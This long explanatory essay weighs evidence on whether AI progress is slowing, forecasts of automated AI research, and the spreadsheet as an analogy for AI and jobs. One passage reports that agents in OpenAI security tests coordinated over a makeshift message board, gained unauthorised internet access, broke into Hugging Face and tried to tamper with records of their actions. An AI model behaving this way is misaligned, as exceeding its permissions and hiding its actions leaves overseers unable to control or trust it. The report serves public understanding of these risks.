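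Karpathy, drawing on self-driving cars, describes reliability as a "march of nines" in which getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%. This implies slow improvement rather than a plateau, but improvement on METR's tasks has been fast. In the chart Naam reproduces, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in early 2026, could complete tasks that take humans four hours with 80% success, nearly ten times the length GPT-5 could manage at that success rate.

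Naam's evidence is the best support for the reliability argument. He calculated from company data that AI reaches 80% success on real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. By his calculation, estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. These figures show that benchmarks greatly overstate reliability at work, but not that reliability is levelling off. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes the company's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over.

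Karpathy's other objection is that models do not keep learning once they are in use. Training fixes a model's internal settings, so it starts each job in the same state, with only the notes and documents someone gives it. A person three months into a job knows which colleague to ask and which part of the system breaks. METR's tasks are a poor test of this kind of learning because each is self-contained. According to Naam, METR knows that experts can often finish its tasks much faster, perhaps up to ten times faster, than the generally skilled programmers whose times it uses as a baseline. Part of that difference comes from the kind of knowledge Karpathy has in mind. Developers work around the problem with longer memories and files of notes, but there is no evidence yet on whether those will be enough.

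### The trend since 2023

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score rose about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate is 14 a year since late 2024.

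Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, and at 16.4 points, slightly faster. METR's latest update is consistent with the faster rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

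Scores have also risen quickly on two tests that once looked very difficult. ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, consists of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. At least two people in a test group had solved each puzzle, while the best AI systems scored in the low single digits. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, a result the foundation verified. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and later solved the last problem no AI had solved. Some of the early difficulty came from faulty problems. Epoch found errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the set in June 2026. The exact size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but a gain this large is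 hard to reconcile with a plateau in mathematics.

These results come from the areas where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that other kinds of task may not have sped up. OpenAI tested messier work by asking ChatGPT users to write down everyday jobs they wanted help with, such as budgeting or arranging care, and to set the marking criteria themselves. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports scores of 49.3% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and 80% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built the test and chose what to publish, so this is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation, but it suggests that the gains extend beyond problems a program can mark.

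### The disappointment over GPT-5

The talk of a slowdown after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 is a useful test of the plateau argument, because it can now be compared with more than a year of later results. Many users had waited more than two years for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-5 was a modest improvement on the models OpenAI had released in between. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4.

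On LessWrong, commenters treated this as evidence against *AI 2027*. One said that the scenario's fastest curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, and did not expect any model that year to have eight times GPT-5's horizon. Another said that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 75%, while the scenario called for 85% by the end of the month. They were right about the timing, since models reached four hours early in 2026. But anyone who took the same numbers as a sign of levelling off was badly wrong, because the horizon at 80% success then doubled more than three times in well under a year.

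In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might by then complete tasks that take people eight hours, with a 50% success rate. He accepted that this had not happened, but calculated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling faster than before, about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

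He also noticed that several companies had by then completed training runs much larger than GPT-4's, and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, without any very large jump in capability, which supports the argument from cost. Since then, many improvements have come in quick succession, each building on the last. A single launch is a poor test of such a trend, especially when people expect a leap because of its name.

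### When the measuring stick runs out

A test with a maximum score stops measuring progress once systems score close to 100%, because their scores would look much the same whether their ability froze or doubled. FrontierMath Tier 4 reached that point in September 2026. Its scores could not have reflected the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, a proof that Anthropic has since shortened from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

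Benchmark scores can also hide a plateau in general ability, because they can rise when a model has seen the questions or when its developer has trained it heavily on similar ones. Sarma and colleagues report that questions from many widely used tests have leaked into training data, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. When researchers replace an old test with a harder one, scores start near zero and climb steeply again, which can look like acceleration even if nothing has changed.

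Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that test scores have a more basic problem than ceilings. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall require a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. No such scale exists for AI ability, so scores can show that one model is better than another, but not reliably how much better. If Lewis is right, any apparent slowdown or speedup depends partly on the test.

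METR's time horizon was meant to solve this by measuring in hours, which have no upper limit. But Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) had to build it from a limited list of existing tasks and 66 new short ones. When a system completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. This is why METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* came to treat values above 16 hours as unreliable. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours. When METR changed its task list in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

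Equal multiples of human time can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks taking people two minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking thirty. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The chart thus made earlier progress look more impressive than it was. The finding also weakens the case for a plateau, since recent systems have improved just as fast on the harder part of the scale.

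Outsiders face the further difficulty that the most capable models may not be public. METR estimated that Anthropic's own capability index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. The acceleration becomes clear when METR includes models the company has not released. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

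### Reports of a slowdown since October 2026

The claim that progress is levelling off persists. On 10 November, a report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI concluded that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Ten days later, METR published the update in which Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement. Both could be right if the gains from making models bigger are shrinking while gains from reinforcement learning and better algorithms make up the difference. Ord's question about how long these substitutes can last would then be the important one.

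The sceptics' best recent evidence also comes from METR's update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models do badly on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed. These results show a large gap between checkable work and work that requires judgement. One round of testing cannot show whether that gap is closing, so the results do not establish that models' judgement has levelled off.

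The reaction to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also in November, resembled the reaction to GPT-5. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Most of the feedback he collected was negative, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with. Leading models from different companies were tied on one widely used index, but competitors can catch up with one another whether progress is fast or slow. The complaints about judgement are harder to dismiss because they match METR's results.

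A future slowdown may also be deliberate. In August, after several laboratories had held back work on their most advanced models, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Pachocki has since proposed that the leading companies agree not to train models past a set perplexity score until they can monitor them properly. If they did, charts of AI capability would flatten, and people who didn't know about the agreement couldn't tell whether the cause was a limit on the technology or a decision about how to use it.

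## The case that AI will soon do AI research

Pachocki is among those who expect AI systems to take over AI research soon. His proposed limit on training would be pointless if progress were about to stall on its own.

For this forecast to come true, AI has to become good at AI research before it is good at most other work, and the gains have to feed quickly into the next AI system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent statement of the case. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. Four of the 22 work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, which benefit when people believe their systems are close to automating AI research. Most of the others are academics or policy researchers.

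They are more confident about automation than about its consequences. They say AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, but only that early evidence suggests this could set off an intelligence explosion.

### Why AI research might come first

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so an agent doesn't need hands or a laboratory to do it. Researchers can also measure many of its results, such as how much computing power a training method needs to reach a given score. Chan and colleagues add that a company that automated its research would gain a large advantage over its rivals, and that AI companies understand their own work better than any other profession's and have better data on it.

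Measurable results matter most, because reinforcement learning depends on checking whether an attempt worked. An agent can change a training program, run it, see whether the model learns faster, and keep the change if it does. In biology, a similar check might take months of experiments.

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that much AI research is really software engineering. Laboratories find many small gains in training data, model design and the tools that run their computers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that these gains make a laboratory's computing power go about four times further each year. If most of the work is software engineering, a system that excels at it can already do much of an AI researcher's job.

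These reasons apply less well to the remaining work. A researcher who proposes a new kind of model may have to wait months, and use a great deal of computing power, to learn whether it works at full size. Tests like this give an AI system few examples to learn from.

### From writing code to choosing what to try

Most researchers who expect AI research to be automated describe roughly the same sequence. AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a project while people choose the direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research by itself. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of 25 interviewed researchers expected something like this sequence.

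*AI 2027* tells this as a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose models are called Agent-1 to Agent-4. Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure the effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments.

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Progress multiplier |
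|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 writes well-specified code but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 designs and runs experiments almost as well as top experts, but is only as good as a weaker OpenBrain scientist at choosing them | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research, and only the best human researchers still add much | 10 |
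| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research | 50 |

Each model helps to build the next. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 work day and night on the training data and new algorithms that lead to Agent-3. Once Agent-3 has automated coding, OpenBrain can quickly build exercises to train its weaker skills. The most important of these is "research taste", the ability to judge what to study and which experiments are worth running. In earlier exercises, a model carried out a set experiment, but in the new ones it gets a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a research problem to solve with a thousand copies of itself.

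AI 2027 allows for large bottlenecks. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding helps less and less. A critic therefore has to show that the bottlenecks are tighter than AI 2027 assumes.

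Progress could run out even with a high multiplier. If researchers without AI would have halved the cost of training a model once a year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the improvements ran out.

The year in *AI 2027* was the one its writers thought most likely, and their medians were later, though readers often take the dates as a firm prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggests that readers treat the timeline as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The writers also thought the sequence from automated coding to superintelligence could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than they described.

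### Is choosing what to try the hard part?

Both optimists and sceptics among Field and colleagues' interviewees thought research taste might be the hardest skill to automate. Fifteen separated having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones, because a model can easily produce many ideas. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones in advance.

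In November 2026, OpenAI staff gave some evidence on whether AI can contribute research ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer, while others complained that the AI's work was poor and had to be checked closely.

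These are a few employees' recollections, and making a suggestion in conversation is much less than choosing a research programme. But they show AI contributing to the part of the work that many people expected it to reach last. A mid-2026 update by the AI Futures Project also mentions preliminary results that put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out the difficult cases that nobody can check quickly.

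### A workforce of copies

A company that trains an AI system as capable as an excellent human researcher can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens models use on research tasks that take up to a working day. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

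The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which are not experts. It also counts labour rather than discoveries, and 20 million researchers sharing the same computers for experiments would spend much of their time waiting. Still, the authors point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if laboratories had a tenth as many researchers as they have now, so it is hard to believe that many more would make no difference.

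Other technologies have helped to improve themselves without an explosion. For example, engineers use better chips to run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over more of the research, so each advance would speed up a larger share of it. They also expect software improvements to feed back faster than chip improvements. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, but a better chip needs factories that take years to build.

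### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues name four frictions and assess the evidence on each.

Diminishing returns are the best-studied obstacle. In fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out. Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. From limited historical data, the authors judge that a fully automated workforce could grow fast enough to overcome this. However, computing power was also growing quickly in the years those data cover, which may make the returns to research look better than they were.

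Computing power and data are the next obstacles. Researchers test new methods on small models because large ones are expensive. If useful tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion in AI progress, but it might if small tests predict large results well enough. Nobody has the evidence to settle which is the case. Models can produce their own training data in mathematics and coding, but it is unclear how well that would work in other fields.

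Some tasks may be hard to automate. In theory, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could make up for this, but there is no evidence on which tasks would remain or how much they would slow the rest. Training also limits the pace, since a major run can take three months or more regardless of the number of researchers. A company could keep training an existing model instead, but it is unclear how much this can improve it.

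The paper concludes that there is a coherent path to an explosion that fits the evidence so far. It also concludes that the gains from automating AI research have not reached the level needed to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close. This is weaker than a prediction. The paper has no direct evidence on hard-to-automate tasks or slow processes, and a path can fit the evidence partly because there is so little of it.

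### Goals and dates

OpenAI has given the clearest timetable of any company. The Decoder reported in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), a person still had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

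OpenAI kept the 2028 date but now describes a researcher that works "under human supervision". Such a system could still transform research, but people would remain involved, whereas in the fastest forecasts AI does the research without them.

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed dated forecasts. They centre on an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

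The group first based its forecasts on METR's time horizons, but decided this method had a serious weakness, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Chan and colleagues tentatively estimate that by mid-2028 AI could automate AI research projects that last months, but the same doubt applies because their estimate extends the METR trend.

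The method the group now prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The model assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes:

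5 months × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-2026, that leads to spring 2028.

Estimates of the present uplift range from 1.04 to 1.2 in a METR study, which METR thought was too low, to the average of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves. The same calculation gives spring 2029 starting from 1.2 and autumn 2027 starting from 4, so this disagreement moves the date by only about a year either way. The doubling time matters more, since one of ten months would move Kokotajlo's date to early 2030. Much of the evidence for the doubling time comes from Anthropic staff estimating their own speed, which is a weak basis for a date.

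The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and the three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed, and the similar dates don't rule that out.

| Who | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | AI that does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 in the scenario |
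| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project (mid-2026) | Automated Coder | 60% chance by January 2030 |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues (September 2026) | AI that completes AI research projects lasting months | Mid-2028, tentatively |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (spring 2026) | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

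The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, close to its experts' median. Part of the gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's comes from definitions. An Automated Coder has to do the coding at an AI company, whereas the panel's AI has to outperform nearly everyone in law, medicine, teaching and every other mainly non-physical job. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it. The panel's dates assume only that such AI arrives before 2100.

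Different definitions do not explain the whole gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about as demanding as the panel's definition, and expects it far sooner. The main disagreement is therefore about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that matches experts at other cognitive tasks. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, but even a large correction could leave the panel's date well after 2030.

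### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 experts in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. These are probably the same 25 experts as in Semafor's report, so the two results should not count as separate evidence.

The researchers divided largely by employer. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises, and some admitted that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage their reputation. Each group has better information on some points and a reason to favor its own view. People who believe in rapid progress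 are also more likely to take jobs at these companies, which need investors to believe in it too.

The study is more useful for learning what would change people's minds than for estimating how common each opinion is. The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 accepted, ten of them found through personal contacts or recommendations. Some participants named AI that could finish 40-hour tasks as a milestone, and one guessed that it might be five doublings away. By November 2026, leading models could reportedly finish software tasks about that long, yet people still direct AI research. Either the milestone comes earlier on the path to automated research than the participants thought, or METR's tasks are easier than the projects they had in mind.

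Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep the models that are best at AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 17 out of 25 for internal use. A company that sold such a model would help its competitors and use up computing power it could spend on research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The strongest argument for release was that companies have to show investors growing sales.

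### Automation that outsiders may not notice

Ball expects extensive automation of AI research, but doubts that most people would notice it. He compares the public to a bystander watching one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to the driver, but to the bystander both cars are just very fast. AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so a dramatic acceleration might look like more of the same, and commentators might conclude that automation had failed.

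He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for improvements to existing methods and 200 explore new ones. If automated workers find many gains that people had no time to look for, efficiency might improve fortyfold a year instead of fourfold. He thinks this unlikely because people may already have found most of the useful gains, in which case the yearly improvement might rise only to eightfold, or to 4.8-fold. All three outcomes could follow from the same degree of automation, so knowing the share of work that AI does is not enough to predict how fast progress will become.

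Ball also identifies a bottleneck that better coding does not remove. Managers have to decide which projects get a laboratory's limited computing power, and a researcher may spend months persuading colleagues that an idea deserves a large experiment. Ball expects this bargaining to be much harder to automate than programming. In *AI 2027*, human researchers still give high-level direction in June 2027, but this stage lasts a few months. If Ball is right that people hold on to these decisions, it could last much longer.

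He also allows for a more radical outcome, in which automated researchers find fundamentally new kinds of AI that their human colleagues can explain but did not invent. In his comparison, this would be the second car learning to fly, which the bystander would notice.

### Slowing the sequence on purpose

Several people who expect AI to take over AI research also want to be able to slow it down. Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki and Clark, want governments to develop ways to pace and limit automated research. Their suggestions include requiring safety measures before a company continues, limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a set period, and preparing to pause particular research projects in data centres. They worry that society would have too little time to adapt, that people would become unable to supervise the systems, and that whoever was ahead could gain too much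 power. They also warn that a government could misuse such rules by slowing every company except one it favoured.

In 2026, OpenAI assigned roughly 1,200 agents to separate security tests. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI soon resumed some training under tighter security, but it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and added further restrictions in August.

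OpenAI has since said that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. In November, it reported that staff time spent on safety and alignment had risen 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers had moved to that work.

A two-week pause makes little difference to forecasts measured in years, but a longer one could make them hard to judge. If an Automated Coder has not arrived by the end of 2028 and the laboratories have held back, the AI Futures Project could reasonably say that the condition for its forecast was not met.

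## Comparing AI to the spreadsheet

Many people outside the AI labs form their expectations of AI by comparing it to the spreadsheet. *The Spreadsheet Decade*, a 2026 issue of the marketing newsletter Behind the CMO, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, brought up the spreadsheet in May when an interviewer asked how close AI was to doing his job. The blog post *What VisiCalc Teaches Us About AI* (2025) goes furthest, saying that people have panicked about office automation before, that this time is no different, and that VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, can prove it.

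The comparison is attractive because accountants became more numerous and more useful after software took over their arithmetic. Whether AI will follow the same course depends on why that happened and whether AI has the features that caused it.

### From paper ledgers to Excel

Before 1979 a spreadsheet was a sheet of paper ruled into rows and columns. An accountant wrote a company's costs and revenues in the boxes, added up every row and column, and copied the totals onto larger sheets. Changing one number meant erasing and recalculating every number that depended on it. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston, says in Goldstein's *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (2015) that a single change could take a day.

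Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, thought of doing this on a computer while watching a lecturer correct figures on a blackboard. He and his friend Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc for the Apple II personal computer, and it went on sale in October 1979. Users could put a formula in a box, such as the sum of the boxes above it, and the program recalculated the whole sheet whenever they changed a number. Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati, told Steven Levy that work that had taken him 20 hours now took 15 minutes (*A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, 1984). Levy also heard of an accountant who finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days, and received praise from the client for working overtime.

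By 1983 a more powerful program, Lotus 1-2-3, had overtaken VisiCalc. Lotus led the market for more than a decade before Microsoft's Excel slowly displaced it, according to Andrew Boyd (2012) of the University of Houston. Businesses needed a few years to accept the first spreadsheets. Bricklin recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *A vision of the computing future* (2012) that he first felt successful when a newspaper described VisiCalc sheets all over Washington while officials tried to understand President Reagan's budget.

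Spreadsheets also let people ask "what if?" as often as they liked, because a new answer took only seconds. A congressional aide told Levy that he could see how ordering fewer tanks would change the defence budget. A property investor in California found that, under the lease he was negotiating, agreeing to a higher rent would reduce the total he paid his landlord. Executives who had made do with quarterly figures could have them monthly, weekly or daily. Frankston noticed that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to do the calculations.

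Spreadsheets led to new kinds of financial work. Companies looking for takeover targets could test one after another on a spreadsheet. In the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, the economics columnist Tim Harford says that countless jobs in high finance consist of changing assumptions and watching the results, and that these jobs barely existed before the spreadsheet.

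### Clerks and accountants in the official figures

The most quoted fact about the spreadsheet is that the United States lost 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks and gained 600,000 accountants. The figures come from Planet Money, the radio programme Goldstein reported for. They cover the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, according to a passage by Harford that John Naughton quotes in *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, so they end in about 2014. Behind the CMO's 2026 newsletter, however, presents them as the change from 1980 to today.

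Official statistics confirm the direction of both changes, but the details are less clear-cut. The starting counts come from the Census Bureau's *Detailed Occupation of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force by Sex* (1984), which includes employed people and unemployed people who had worked before. Later counts come from Data USA's *Accountants & auditors*, a web page of population statistics, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an occupational guide that counts jobs, not people.

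| Year | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Accountants and auditors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,704,744 | 646,490 | Census Bureau |
| 1980 | 1,895,473 | 1,012,857 | Census Bureau |
| 2014 | | 1,927,085 | Data USA |
| About 2023 | 1,735,800 | | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2024 | | 1,714,965 | Data USA |

On these counts, the number of accountants rose by about 914,000 between 1980 and 2014, 50% more than in the popular story. But the boom began before the spreadsheet. The number of accountants grew by 57% in the 1970s, or 4.6% a year, and the April 1980 census came only six months after VisiCalc went on sale. Growth then slowed to an average of 1.9% a year from 1980 to 2014. The number of financial managers also grew in the 1970s, by 86%. Nobody knows how many accountants there would have been without spreadsheets, but the figures do not show that spreadsheets sped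 up hiring.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *Predicting AI job exposure* that another cause was changes in regulation, which created new accounting requirements and led to a one-off surge in hiring of certified accountants.

Clerks also made up a shrinking share of the labour force before 1980. Their number grew by 11% in the 1970s, while the labour force grew by 30%. The number of billing and calculating machine operators halved, probably because companies were already moving such work to large computers. The number of clerks later fell slowly, from about 1.97 million in 1983 to 1.73 million in 1998, according to household surveys. The size of the fall is uncertain. Measured from the 1980 census to the Bureau's recent job count, it is about 160,000, well short of 400,000, though people with two bookkeeping jobs count twice in the Bureau's figure.

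Part of the change happened within the clerks' jobs, as some took on more skilled work under the same title. In a 2004 guide, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected less demand for specialised clerks and more for bookkeepers who could handle all of a firm's accounts, because employers were asking these bookkeepers to do much of the work of accountants.

In recent years both trends in the famous story have reversed. The number of accountants fell by 11% between 2014 and 2024. The number of clerks working full-time fell from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 657,000 in 2019, then rose to 890,000 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics series *Employed full time*. That series is erratic, falling by 91,000 in 2024 and rising by 112,000 in 2025, so it is weak evidence of a recovery.

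*CPAs Not Wanted*, a 2026 article in the trade publication CPA Trendlines, reports that accounting firms have cut 3,670 clerks since 2021 and added 3,930 accountants and auditors. They have also added 14,710 software developers, data scientists and computing managers, so most of these new jobs went to people who are not accountants.

### Mistakes that nobody caught

Fast recalculation also let people spread mistakes quickly. Levy reports that in 1984 a Texas oil and gas company fired several executives after errors in a spreadsheet model cost it millions of dollars on an acquisition. Harford describes how the economists Carmen Reinhart and Ken Rogoff left several countries out of an influential calculation by not dragging a formula down five more cells. At the bank JP Morgan, someone divided a measure of risk by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This halved the apparent risk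 and contributed to the bank's $6 billion loss.

Most errors cost far less, but they are common. Office Watch's *The Tyranny and History of Spreadsheets over 700 years* cites an analysis of spreadsheets from the energy company Enron that found at least one error in about a quarter of the workbooks. In a *Financial Times* essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *Is AI Another VisiCalc Moment?* (2024), Harford blames the spread of spreadsheets to people who are not accountants and who use them without the checks that accountants developed over centuries. He finds this an alarmingly good parallel for generative AI.

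The economist Brad DeLong describes careful professionals' rule for Excel in his introduction to Davies (2026), in *snobby about excel*. People could do what they liked in Excel for their own use, but somebody had to rebuild, check and take responsibility for anything that mattered. People did not always follow this rule, as Reinhart and Rogoff's paper showed.

### What people expect of AI as a result

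Harford's main argument is that technology seldom takes whole jobs. More often it removes the parts that are easy to automate and leaves people to adapt to the rest. For accountants this went well, because the boring parts disappeared. He contrasts them with warehouse workers who wear a headset called the Jennifer Unit, which tells them each small step to take. Their employer automated the last part of the job that needed thought. So even in Harford's account, the work left over can be better or worse than the old job.

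Evans expects demand to grow. A discounted cash flow analysis, which values a company by estimating the money it will earn and what that is worth today, might once have taken a week. If it takes 30 seconds, analysts will probably do many more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency in using something can increase its total use. Evans made the same point in his 2023 essay, *AI and the automation of work*, noting that firms hired far more clerks after typewriters and adding machines arrived. In his 2026 essay he adds that people also start doing different analysis, so accountants keep their job title while their work changes.

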